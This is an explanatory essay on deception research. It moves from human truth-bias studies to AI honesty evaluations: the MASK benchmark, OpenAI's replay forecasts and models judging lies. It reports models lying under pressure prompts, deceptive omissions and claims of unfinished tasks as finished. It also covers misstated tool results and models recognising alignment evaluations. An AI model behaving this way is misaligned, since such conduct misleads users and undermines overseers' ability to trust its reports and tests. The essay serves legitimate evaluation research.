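Judee Burgoon, who co-developed interpersonal deception theory, objects on different grounds. Her theory holds that people in a conversation are sensitive to whether the other person is lying, which would make the formula a poor guide to real interaction. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to Burgoon, argues that truth bias makes people insensitive to deception whether or not they are interacting. Bond and DePaulo's evidence gives Burgoon little support. In 11 studies that made the comparison, people who talked to the speaker were not significantly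 better at telling truths from lies than people who only observed. People who see a speaker being questioned become more likely to believe the answers without becoming more accurate, which Levine calls the probing effect, though well-chosen questions can improve accuracy.

### When nobody asks about honesty

All of these figures come from experiments in which researchers asked people to look for lies. Truth-default theory is mainly about what people do when nobody has asked, and there is much less evidence about that.

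To study the truth default, a researcher has to show people messages without mentioning honesty and see whether they bring up deception themselves. Clare (2014) reports in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* that people seldom do in the kind of study typical of the field. Levine makes a stronger claim, citing a 2020 video-clip experiment he ran with Carter and Moore. He writes that without a prompt, deception often doesn't come to mind, and accuracy at detecting lies as they are told approaches zero.

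In the Park–Levine formula, someone who never considers deception judges every truth correctly (T = 100%) and every lie incorrectly (L = 0%), so their accuracy equals H, the proportion of messages that are honest. The laboratory average of 54% could therefore be too low for the truths people hear in ordinary life and far too high for the lies.

This evidence is weaker than the review of prompted judges for two reasons. Participants who don't mention deception may still have had doubts, and people watching a stranger's video in a laboratory usually have nothing to lose by believing it. Clare points out that people clearly do judge honesty in daily life, and suggests that a personal stake in the outcome is one thing that makes them start.

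### Whether understanding means believing

Levine's theory drew on Gilbert's idea that people believe a statement as they take it in. In Gilbert's account, which psychologists call Spinozan after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, no amount of effort or forewarning prevents that initial belief. In Levine's theory, by contrast, people who already have a reason for suspicion can withhold belief from the start.

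If Gilbert is right, disbelief needs an extra step, so it should be slower and harder than belief, and distracted people should be more credulous. Street reviews several experiments that contradict this. When people expect lies, they lean towards disbelief from the earliest moments and reach it as quickly as belief. In a 1997 experiment, Millar and Millar made some participants suspicious and gave some of those a demanding mental task. Gilbert's account predicts that the task would reduce their accusations of lying. They made 7.4% more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

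Nadarevic and Erdfelder suggest that the evidence for Gilbert's account comes only from situations where people have no background knowledge and the statements are uninformative. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum still defends Gilbert's account.

These experiments are also a problem for Levine, though this only became clear later. In 2015, Street wrote that he could not tell whether truth-default theory predicts that disbelief takes more effort. In 2021, Levine wrote that suspicion, doubt and distrust "require activation and cognitive effort", which, taken at face value, is close to the prediction that failed in these experiments.

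Levine does have a possible answer, which is that asking someone to judge whether a statement is true already takes them out of the default, so the speed of their response is weak evidence of what happens when nobody asks. This answer is consistent with his theory, but it makes the theory harder to test, because most ways of measuring whether someone believes a message involve asking.

### Belief as an informed guess

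Street rejects the idea of a default. In his adaptive lie detector account, people use information about the particular statement, such as a confession or a telling detail, and general information, such as "salespeople often lie to me" or "most people are honest". They rely on general information when they have little to go on in the statement itself. Because signs of lying are nearly always weak and most people are honest, they usually guess "honest". On this account, truth bias is a sensible guess, and it should turn into a bias towards disbelief wherever people expect lies.

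Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, tested this with an invented trivia game. They told participants that players had a chance to cheat and that all of them later denied cheating. Participants saw one behaviour at a time, such as a higher-pitched voice, and guessed whether the player was lying. They learned from feedback how informative each behaviour was. A player who showed a given behaviour might be honest 80%, 20% or, if the behaviour was uninformative, 50% of the time.

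The researchers then told half the participants that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat. They told the other half that it was so hard that most players must have cheated. When the sign was useless, participants who expected honesty judged 67% of the denials honest, compared with 41% for those who expected cheating. The more informative the sign was, the less these expectations affected participants' judgments.

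Participants' answers also closely matched their beliefs about the players. Across all the signs, the two groups called 57% and 41% of the denials honest. When asked what share of players had cheated, the groups gave estimates implying that 55.5% and 41.5% were honest. Participants seem to have guessed in proportion to what they expected, although some may have based their estimates on the answers they had just given.

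The finding affects the accuracy that the Park–Levine formula predicts. A useless sign doesn't help people tell truths from lies, so those who call 67% of denials honest will be right about 67% of truths and 33% of lies. Those who call 41% honest will be right about 41% of truths and 59% of lies. If nine players in ten were lying, the formula gives an accuracy of 36% for the trusting group and 57% for the suspicious one. Street predicts this reversal, with accuracy *rising* as lies become more common, whenever people expect to hear lies and have little other evidence. The base-rate experiments of Levine and his colleagues can't rule it out unless they also change what the judges expect.

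Levine can reply that being told most players cheated is a trigger, which would explain why participants became suspicious. Street objects that the list of triggers is open-ended. If anything that leads someone to suspect a lie can count as a trigger, the theory can explain every accusation after the fact without having predicted it. That objection seems fair, although researchers can manipulate at least one trigger, motive, in advance.

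Levine and Street do disagree about whether truth bias can fall below 50%. Levine reports that it has always been above 50% in his own research, and holds that suspicion weakens the veracity effect without reversing it. Street and colleagues found 41% in their trivia experiment, though participants never saw or heard a speaker and were given only a description of one behaviour. Street also cites research in which police officers, who expect people to lie to them, disbelieve more often than they believe. He acknowledges that suspicion sometimes only reduces truth bias, as it did in the 1999 experiments by Levine, Park and McCornack, and suggests that people may combine a new suspicion with their long experience of honesty.

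A 2013 experiment by Bond, Howard, Hutchison and Masip is also hard for Street's account to explain. Judges who knew only whether the speaker had an incentive to lie were almost always right, because the incentive perfectly predicted lying. When they could also see the speaker's behaviour, their accuracy fell to just under 80%. People who adapted well to the available evidence would have ignored the behaviour. Street replies that his account doesn't cover how people choose between several pieces of specific evidence. That is true, but it means the account leaves out much of what judges have to do.

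In their joint comparison, Levine and Street still disagree about the process behind belief. In Street's adaptive account, people weigh evidence in the same way whether they end up believing or disbelieving, whereas in truth-default theory belief is passive and only disbelief needs a trigger. Street's account better fits people who have to say whether someone is lying. When he and Richardson let participants answer "unsure", truth bias shrank, as expected if much of the bias comes from guessing. But that experiment can't show what people do when they aren't asked for a verdict, and the most distinctive claim of Levine's theory is about that situation.

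### Vigilance without suspicion

In a 2010 paper on what they call epistemic vigilance, Dan Sperber and his colleagues argue that people could not have evolved to depend on communication unless they also had ways to avoid being misled. In their account, trust is reasonable because listeners keep a light check on who is speaking and on whether the message fits what they already know, much as pedestrians in a crowd avoid collisions without thinking about each one.

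According to Levine's truth-default theory, people accept messages passively until a trigger appears. Sperber's view predicts that they can reject an implausible claim or discount an unreliable source even when no one has raised the subject of lying. Research on children broadly supports Sperber's view. Street cites studies in which children as young as four didn't believe everything they were told, and used specific evidence about a speaker or claim when they had it. These findings count against the idea that people believe everything, but Levine doesn't claim that they do.

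Levine's strongest evidence against constant vigilance is that people seldom suspect research confederates or mention deception unprompted. If people are always checking, they miss a great deal. Sperber's supporters could reply that confederates give listeners no reason for suspicion, because the story is plausible and the setting is respectable. The two views may also be closer than they look. A contradiction can trigger suspicion only if the listener is already comparing the message with something, and that comparison is at least a minimal form of vigilance.

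### When believing pays

Whichever account is right about the mechanism, the case for believing people depends on how often they are honest and what a mistake costs. Suppose a listener has no useful evidence about a particular message. Believing it risks being deceived, with an expected cost of (1 − H) × D, where D is the cost of believing a lie. Rejecting it risks throwing away a truth, with an expected cost of H × R, where R is the cost of doing that. Believing is the better policy when

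D / R < H / (1 − H)

With H at 0.9, the right-hand side is 9, so believing is better unless being fooled is more than nine times as bad as wrongly doubting. When a colleague says the meeting has moved to three o'clock, believing is clearly better. Now suppose that 99% of callers who claim to be from the bank are genuine, and one asks a customer to move her savings. The right-hand side is now 99, but losing her savings would be far more than 99 times as bad as the trouble of hanging up and calling the bank's own number, so doubting is better.

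Levine similarly advises trust where most people are honest and being duped does little harm, and suspicion where deception is common or especially damaging. It is hard to know when to be suspicious, though, and a stranger's manner helps little. The average judge calls 48% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, so the impression that someone is lying multiplies the odds that they are by only about 1.2. If the speaker had a 90% chance of being honest before that impression, the chance is still 88% afterwards.

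People can judge much more accurately whether a statement is true when they have evidence about its content. In an experiment by Blair, Levine and Shaw, people were better at detecting lies about a crime when they knew details such as where it happened and what the thief took. Street defends truth bias as a sensible guess, but he wants people who make consequential judgements to say "unsure" until they have this kind of evidence.

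Believing by default fails most clearly when a listener assumes the usual rate of honesty in a situation where it doesn't hold. Levine (2022) argues that people's vulnerability to deception varies widely between situations. He suggests that in politics, people are more likely to accept an implausible falsehood if it fits their own beliefs or those of the people around them, or if they have heard it often, none of which makes the claim more likely to be true.

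The rate of honesty also differs between speakers. Suppose 100 people each make 20 statements a day, and five of them tell half of the day's 100 lies. Overall, 95% of statements are honest, but the rate is 50% for the five and about 97% for the other 95. A listener who believes everyone will trust the five as much as the rest. Some of the five may be people close to her. Sanchez notes that in a 2002 study by Park and colleagues, most of the lies people discovered came from friends, partners, relatives and others they knew.

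## Deciding what counts as an AI lie and which conversations to count

To know whether someone lied, a listener has to know what the speaker believed, and with people that usually means guessing. Language models are easier to study because a researcher can ask the same question again in a new conversation, where a false answer gains nothing, and compare the two replies.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, introduced a test called MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. The paper defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes, made to get someone to accept it as true. In practice, the test treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives when nothing is pushing it to deceive, provided that it also answers related questions consistently.

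### Asking the same question twice

MASK has 1,500 items, 500 of which the researchers keep private to check for models that have learned the public ones. Each item has one checkable claim, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, along with neutral questions about the claim and a human-written pressure prompt. The prompt describes a situation where the truth conflicts with a goal. For example, the model may have to draft a press statement for an organisation that would look better if the claim were false.

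*MASK*, Scale Labs' leaderboard page for the test, gives an example of a neutral question, which asks whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester asks the model this three times. If the answers differ, the model has no stable belief, and the item cannot count as a lie. If they agree, the tester asks two related questions to check that the belief is consistent. In a separate conversation, the tester gives the model the pressure prompt once. In an invented example, that prompt might tell the model to act as a publicist who has to sell tickets to see the mammoths.

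A second language model reads each reply and identifies which answer, if any, the reply commits to. An ordinary program then compares the answer given under pressure with the neutral one. The reply under pressure counts as a lie if the two answers differ, as honest if they match, and as an evasion if it doesn't commit to an answer.

Ren and colleagues divided the work this way because a judge was unreliable when it had to decide in one step whether two replies conflicted. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also followed up GPT-4o's replies with a question meant to take the model out of its assigned role and get it to admit any falsehood. Excluding evasions, the model's answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. This match is weaker support than it seems, because a model could admit that a statement was false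 even if it had only been playing a role.

MASK does not test intent, so it was designed to include only situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone. It also avoids prompts that claim new evidence has come to light, since those might change the model's belief rather than lead it to hide that belief.

One type of item needs no neutral questions because the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) states the relevant fact and encourages the model to tell the user something different. These items make up 27% of the private set. They are probably the clearest cases of lying in the test, since there is little doubt about what information the model had.

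In Ren and colleagues' 2025 results, Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of items, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. These models are now old, but they published enough detail to show how much such figures depend on the scoring.

### Evasions and omissions

MASK's standard honesty score is the share of items on which the model did not lie, so evasions and items on which the model had no stable belief raise the score as much as honest answers do. The last column of the table counts only items where the model had a stable belief and took a position.

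| Model | Lied | Honest | Evaded or had no belief | Lies as a share of positions taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% | 27.7% | 38.9% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 49% |

Llama 3.1 405B looks more honest than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the standard score, but marginally less honest when evasions and cases with no belief are excluded. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lying rate of all those tested, but it held a correct belief on only 23% of items. Small models also fail the consistency checks more often, so it probably had few stable beliefs to contradict.

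This affects one of Ren and colleagues' main findings, that larger models know more but are no more honest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60). The correlation was still negative but weaker without the items where a model had no belief.

In the comments on the test's announcement, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, one of the researchers argues for keeping evasions in the denominator, because a model that always evades tells no lies. That is right if the aim is to measure how often a model's responses contain a lie. The case for keeping items on which the model has no belief is much weaker, because a model can't lie about them and including them makes ignorant models look honest.

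Some evasions are deceptive. Suppose an investor asks a company's chatbot whether the company made a profit last year. The chatbot has the accounts, which show a loss, but it talks about growing sales instead. Nothing it says is false, but the investor may come to believe that the company made a profit. The same researcher acknowledges that MASK classifies omissions like this as evasions, even though they manipulate what the user believes.

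The published figures can't show how many evasions are deceptive omissions, but they do set an upper limit. If every response in the "evaded or had no belief" column were a deceptive omission, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have deceived someone on 52% of items instead of 27%. The true figure must be lower, because the column also includes plain refusals and cases where the model had no belief.

Under Levine's definition, an omission is deception but not a lie, so it should be counted separately. The distinction matters most when comparing AI with people. Participants who kept the 1996 diaries or answered the 2008 American survey were told to count misleading truths as lies, so those results are based on a broader definition of lying than a MASK score is.

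### Role-play and lies to order

False statements that a model makes because of its instructions are harder to deal with. A model tells an **incentive-only lie** only because lying serves its assigned goal, and an **instructed lie** because the prompt orders it to. A sales assistant that denies a known fault to close a deal has told an incentive-only lie. If its instructions were to tell every customer that the product has no faults, the same denial would be an instructed lie.

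MASK includes both prompts that directly ask the model to take a position that contradicts its beliefs and prompts that don't. The researchers filtered out prompts that told the model to lie or fabricate, but according to Scale Labs, direct requests to contradict its beliefs still make up 15–25% of most types of item and about half of the items that ask for disinformation. Given how many items of each type the private set contains, that is roughly 19–28% of the set.

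The effect of excluding direct requests to lie depends on how readily a model obeys them. Suppose a model lies on 45% of all items, and a quarter of the items directly ask for a lie. If it obeys every request, excluding them lowers its lying rate to about 27%. If it lies equally often on both kinds of item, the rate stays at 45%.

Instructed lies are worth counting because they can do as much harm as any others, but a rate that combines them with incentive-only lies is not much use to someone concerned with only one kind. Instructed lies mainly show whether a model will refuse an order to lie, which matters to someone worried about scammers. Someone deciding whether to trust a coding agent's account of its own work has more use for the rate of incentive-only lies, which shows whether the model will deceive people without being told to.

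A model that is role-playing may not be asserting anything, in which case it is not lying. An actor who claims to be the Prince of Denmark is not lying, because the audience knows it is watching a play. xAI, which makes the Grok models, applies similar reasoning to MASK. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives results for MASK-Rectified, a version that does not count a response as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing. On this version, Grok 4.5 was dishonest on 0.67% of items and Grok 4.6 on 1.90%.

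Those are very low rates. By contrast, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025, above its own threshold of 50%. The drop from 72% to 2% doesn't measure how much more honest Grok has become, because the models are different, xAI has changed the grading, and it uses a dataset that it describes only as derived from MASK. A score for Grok 4.6 under the original grading would show how much of the drop comes from the model.

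Models can reach low lying rates without a change in grading, though. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, the honesty score is 60% for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a MASK honesty rate of 95.4% for that model. If Anthropic scored evasions the way Scale does, Mythos Preview lied on 4.6% of items.

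Leaving out role-play is reasonable when everyone involved knows about the role. But xAI's footnote on grading refers to a model that is aware of playing a part, whereas Levine's definition depends on whether the speaker signals the falsehood to the listener. If a customer chatting with "Sam from the service team" doesn't know that a system prompt tells Sam to deny a fault, the denial is still a lie, even though Sam is a role. A better rule would excuse a false statement only if the people it reaches can tell that it is part of a performance.

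That rule would still count many of the MASK items in which a model writes a false press statement for a user, because the public doesn't know the statement is false, even though the user does. Ren and colleagues say they left out clear role-play and obviously fictional settings from the start, so they and xAI evidently disagree about how much role-play remains in MASK.

### Tests built to tempt

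Even with a settled definition of lying, a model's lying rate depends on which conversations the researcher examines. MASK is a **pressure test**, an evaluation built from situations chosen because they make a model more likely to lie. An **ordinary-use sample** is instead a random sample of real conversations, or a replay of such a sample with a new model. The two methods can give rates for the same model that differ more than tenfold.

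MASK selected heavily for prompts that elicit deception. Contributors wrote the pressure prompts adversarially against seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one criterion for keeping a prompt was that it had drawn a deceptive response. About 65% of the prompts passed the filtering. A lying rate of 45% on such a set depends on the prompts as much as on the model.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card includes results from both kinds of sample. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The judge can check for this by comparing the response with the chain of thought, without a second, neutral conversation. That makes the definition practical for ordinary conversations, but only if the model's written reasoning is legible and reveals the deception.

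| Sample | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | o3's rate divided by gpt-5-thinking's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 2.8 |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 5.5 |
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% | 9.7 |
| Ordinary conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 |

The newer model did better in every row, but it improved most on two of the tests and least in ordinary conversations. This may be because OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on the same kinds of impossible task and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The tests may therefore overstate how much more honest the model became elsewhere.

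A fourth test, AbstentionBench, supports this explanation. It is a set of flawed or unanswerable questions from other researchers, Kirichenko and colleagues. o3 declined to answer 44% of the questions it should have declined, and gpt-5-thinking declined 53%, a much smaller improvement. However, the test measures something broader than deception, since a model can answer an unanswerable question by mistake.

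The rate in ordinary use depends on how often users tempt the model as well as on how it responds. Let t be the share of ordinary requests that tempt a model to lie, p its lying rate on those requests, and q its lying rate on all the others. Then

lying rate = t × p + (1 − t) × q

Suppose a model lies in response to 20% of impossible tasks and never lies otherwise. If 5% of requests are impossible, it lies in response to 1% of all requests. A pressure test estimates how often the model lies when tempted, and is accurate only if its temptations resemble the ones that users create. It doesn't measure how often users create them. The die-roll experiments on people have the same limitation.

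Pressure tests are still the better way to find rare but serious lies, since a random sample may contain none. They also work before a model has any users.

### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published deployment simulation, a way to get a sample of ordinary use for a model that hasn't been released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

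The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model writes the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A model judge (GPT-5 Thinking, with fixed instructions for each category of misbehaviour) then labels every response, and the share it flags is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers check the forecast by running the same judge on real conversations with the new model.

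They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories and gave the results per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one model response. The table shows six categories that involve deception or overclaiming.

| What the model does | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
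| Presents as true what its reasoning indicates is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Claims to have finished a task it has not finished | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Misstates or invents results from its tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 49 | 15 | 35 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |

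Counting only the first row, which is the closest match to a lie, gives GPT-5.4 a flag rate of 0.32%. Counting all six rows gives at most 1.1%, since some responses may fall into more than one category. But a false claim to have finished a task may be an honest mistake, and overconfidence is not always dishonest. So the choice of definition can change the rate more than threefold in ordinary use too.

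The forecasts were useful, but their accuracy varied. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It predicted that the rate in the first row would halve, but it rose. The largest error was a 21-fold underestimate for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

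Across 60 comparisons from three releases, forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. However, a high correlation is easier to achieve when some categories are a hundred times more common than others. Assuming that rates will stay the same from one model to the next provides a tougher comparison. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half, it was more accurate in 8.

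Williams and colleagues registered predictions before GPT-5.4 came out, but afterwards improved their method and replaced them, so the final predictions were not quite forecasts made before the release. They replaced them before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, which rules out adjusting the predictions to match the results. They later found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for the first row as 74 instead of 268, which had made the simulation look better than it was, and corrected the error.

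Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real product, and fewer from changes in what users asked. Rates also drifted while a model was in use, and for the median category they varied more during that time than between one model and the next. A lying rate therefore needs a date as well as a model's name, although the drift is hard to interpret because OpenAI was changing system prompts during this period.

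### Whether models can tell

Replays also look much less like tests than conventional evaluations do. Williams and colleagues showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The false alarms mostly involved users trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

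That experiment measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. The researchers also searched the model's chains of thought to see how often it mentions being tested unprompted. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was in an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of runs on a set of tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replays.

A model that recognises a test may lie less than usual, so that the test understates its lying. It may also treat the situation as a game and lie more than it would to a real customer, which is close to xAI's worry about role-play. Either way, the lying rate from a test that models can recognise is a doubtful guide to how often they lie elsewhere.

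### Conversations outside the sample

The 1.3 million conversations come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so they are not a random sample of everything people do with those models. Williams and colleagues also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments and temporary chats, as well as traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from the API, which other companies use to build on the models. Leaving out API and Codex traffic could matter a good deal, because gpt-5-thinking's deception rate was highest on the coding test of the three tests in the GPT-5 card.

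Agents are difficult to replay because a replayed agent could delete a real file or send a real message. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. That model had access to the original session and the code as it stood at the time. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. So it seems possible to extend the method to coding agents, but the published forecasts for ChatGPT don't cover them.

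Outside researchers cannot access private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that participants had agreed to publish. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts are too imprecise to compare two similar models, but good enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.01%.

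The lying rate also depends on whether one counts responses or conversations. OpenAI's rates are per response, and a conversation may contain many responses. If 1% of responses contained a lie and the lies were independent, about 10% of ten-response conversations would contain at least one. But lies are probably not independent. When Ren and colleagues gave GPT-4o each pressure prompt ten times, it lied at least once on 63.0% of items, compared with 44.5% on a single run. If every run had an independent 44.5% chance of a lie, the ten-run figure would have been nearly 100%, so GPT-4o evidently lied repeatedly on some prompts and rarely or never on others.

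### When no lies turn up

Lies are rare enough in ordinary use that a small sample may easily contain none. For example, if a model lies in 0.32% of its responses, someone who checks 300 at random has a 38% chance of finding no lies, which would make the model look perfectly honest.

What a count of zero does provide is an upper limit. Suppose a researcher checks n responses and finds no lies. If the true lying rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would make the result less than 5% likely, so the limit is the value of p for which

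(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, finding no lies in 300 responses puts an upper limit of 1% on the lying rate, and finding none in 1,500 lowers the limit to 0.2%. To rule out a rate of 0.003%, a researcher needs 3/0.00003, or 100,000, responses without a lie.

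Williams and colleagues wanted to show that GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or above, and used around 700,000 conversations. By the rule of three, finding no cases in a sample that size would rule out rates above 0.0004%. But they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. Under those assumptions, a behaviour has to appear about 20 times on average for the audit to notice it reliably, which is about 0.003% of 700,000 conversations.

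Random sampling becomes impractical for still rarer events. Ruling out a lie that occurs once in ten million responses would take a sample of 30 million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately including more of the conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for their overrepresentation. This would combine the efficiency of a pressure test with the realism of ordinary use, if the researchers know which conversations are risky.

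The rule of three also assumes that the responses are a random, independent sample of the conversations being studied, and that the judge catches every lie. A check of 100,000 holiday plans can't be used to set an upper limit on how often a coding agent lies about its tests. If the judge misses half of the lies, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

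## How human and model judges label statements

The number of lies missed depends partly on who or what judges the statements. To label AI responses, researchers rely on students, outside experts, members of their own team and, increasingly, other language models. One reason for using models is that people are slow. In *LH-Deception* (2025), an expert needed three hours to check 16 rounds of work by an AI agent. If each of the 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed took as long to check as one round, a single expert would need more than a century of full-time work.

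Most of the evidence on truth bias, in people and in models, comes from experiments in which judges look for lies in human statements and usually see only the words. The results may not carry over to a judge that checks an AI system's claims against a log.

### Language models judging human statements

Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgements from people and language models about human statements. People called 59–64% of the statements honest and were right 50–53% of the time. The models called 67–99% of them honest. GPT-4 also did not suspect deception when nobody asked it about honesty, which matches how truth-default theory describes people.

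The share of statements that models called honest varies widely because the researchers worded their prompts differently. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) lists the earlier results by prompt. When a neutral prompt asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, the models called 99% of statements honest and caught 1% of the lies. When the prompt warned that the text might be deceptive, they called 97% honest and caught only 5% of the lies. When it said that half of the statements were deceptive, they caught 45% of the lies but still called 67% of the statements honest.

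Barkett and colleagues tested eight newer models with the same three kinds of prompt. Each model judged 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half fake, under each prompt, making 4,800 judgements in all. For six of the models, the table shows the share of reviews each one called honest. Developers train reasoning models to work through intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Neutral question | Warning of possible deception | Told that half are deceptive |
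|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% |

Across the three prompts, the reasoning models called 59% of reviews honest and the others 71%. Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less truth-biased than other models but more truth-biased than people. Their figures don't support the comparison with people, since 59% is at the bottom of the human range of 59–64%. The difference between models is also inconsistent, since it holds for the OpenAI and Anthropic pairs, but DeepSeek's reasoning model was more truth-biased than its other model under every prompt.

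Some models did very well on truths and very badly on lies. GPT-4.1 recognised 98% of the genuine reviews but caught only 16% of the fakes. o4-mini, a reasoning model that is not in the table, caught 7% of the fakes with the neutral question and 32% when told that half were deceptive. The veracity effect is enough to explain this pattern in models that label nearly everything honest. Barkett and colleagues call it sycophancy, which usually means agreeing with the user too readily, but the prompts contain no user opinion to agree with.

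The warning affected two of the reasoning models differently. o3 detected more of the fake reviews (75%, up from 59%) and recognised almost as many genuine ones as before. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the published figures imply that it detected about 80% of the fakes, up from 53%, but recognised fewer than 40% of the genuine reviews, down from 86%. Its overall accuracy fell by ten percentage points. Because the same warning can make one model more accurate and another less so, a researcher who changes models needs to test the prompt again.

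o3's best accuracy, 74.5%, is far above the human average of 54%, but hotel reviews may be an unusually easy test. The dataset has been public since 2011, so the models may have seen it in training. Barkett and colleagues think the effect of this is negligible, though they did not test it. The people who built the dataset also took the genuine reviews from real sources and commissioned the fakes separately. A judge could therefore score well by noticing differences between the two sources that have nothing to do with lying.

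### How instructions turn trust into suspicion

In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) suspected that much of the reported success at detecting lies in text comes from quirks in the datasets. They asked people to argue in writing for a given statement and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, even if the statement was true. Several kinds of model that had done well on older datasets performed near chance on these texts, in both German and English.

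The language models called most of the arguments honest, and larger models were no less prone to this. When the researchers prompted them to reason step by step, the models leaned towards "deceptive" instead. The models' stated reasons suggest that they treated factual correctness and personal opinions as signs of honesty. A judge that treats correctness this way will tend to count an AI's honest mistakes as lies.

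Suspicion also appeared without step-by-step prompting. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, describes 12 experiments in which Markowitz, Levine and their colleagues gave recordings of people to more than 19,000 AI personas, copies of a model that each play a character. In one experiment, the personas correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, a judge with those rates would call just 17% of statements honest and be right 53% of the time. The personas instead leaned towards belief when they judged what people said about their friends. The choice of character, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, made no meaningful difference.

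Markowitz and Levine's 2026 study, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, is the largest test so far with newer models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash made 39,200 judgements of hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews about cheating. Each prompt set out the principles of one of seven theories of deception. For half of the judgements, the model also received passages from that theory's main publications. Accuracy was about 54.5% with or without the passages.

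Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8% across the theories, but truth bias ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. The most suspicious judges followed the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details someone could check. The most trusting followed truth-default theory. Given 100 statements, the trusting judges would report about 12 lies and the suspicious ones about 68, though neither group would be much better than chance at identifying the lies. When a judge has little evidence, how many statements it flags as lies depends mostly on its instructions.

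The average truth bias across all the judgements was 58.3%, close to the 57% that Bond and DePaulo found for people. But every prompt included a theory, so the average depends on which seven theories the researchers chose and does not show the models' truth bias without one.

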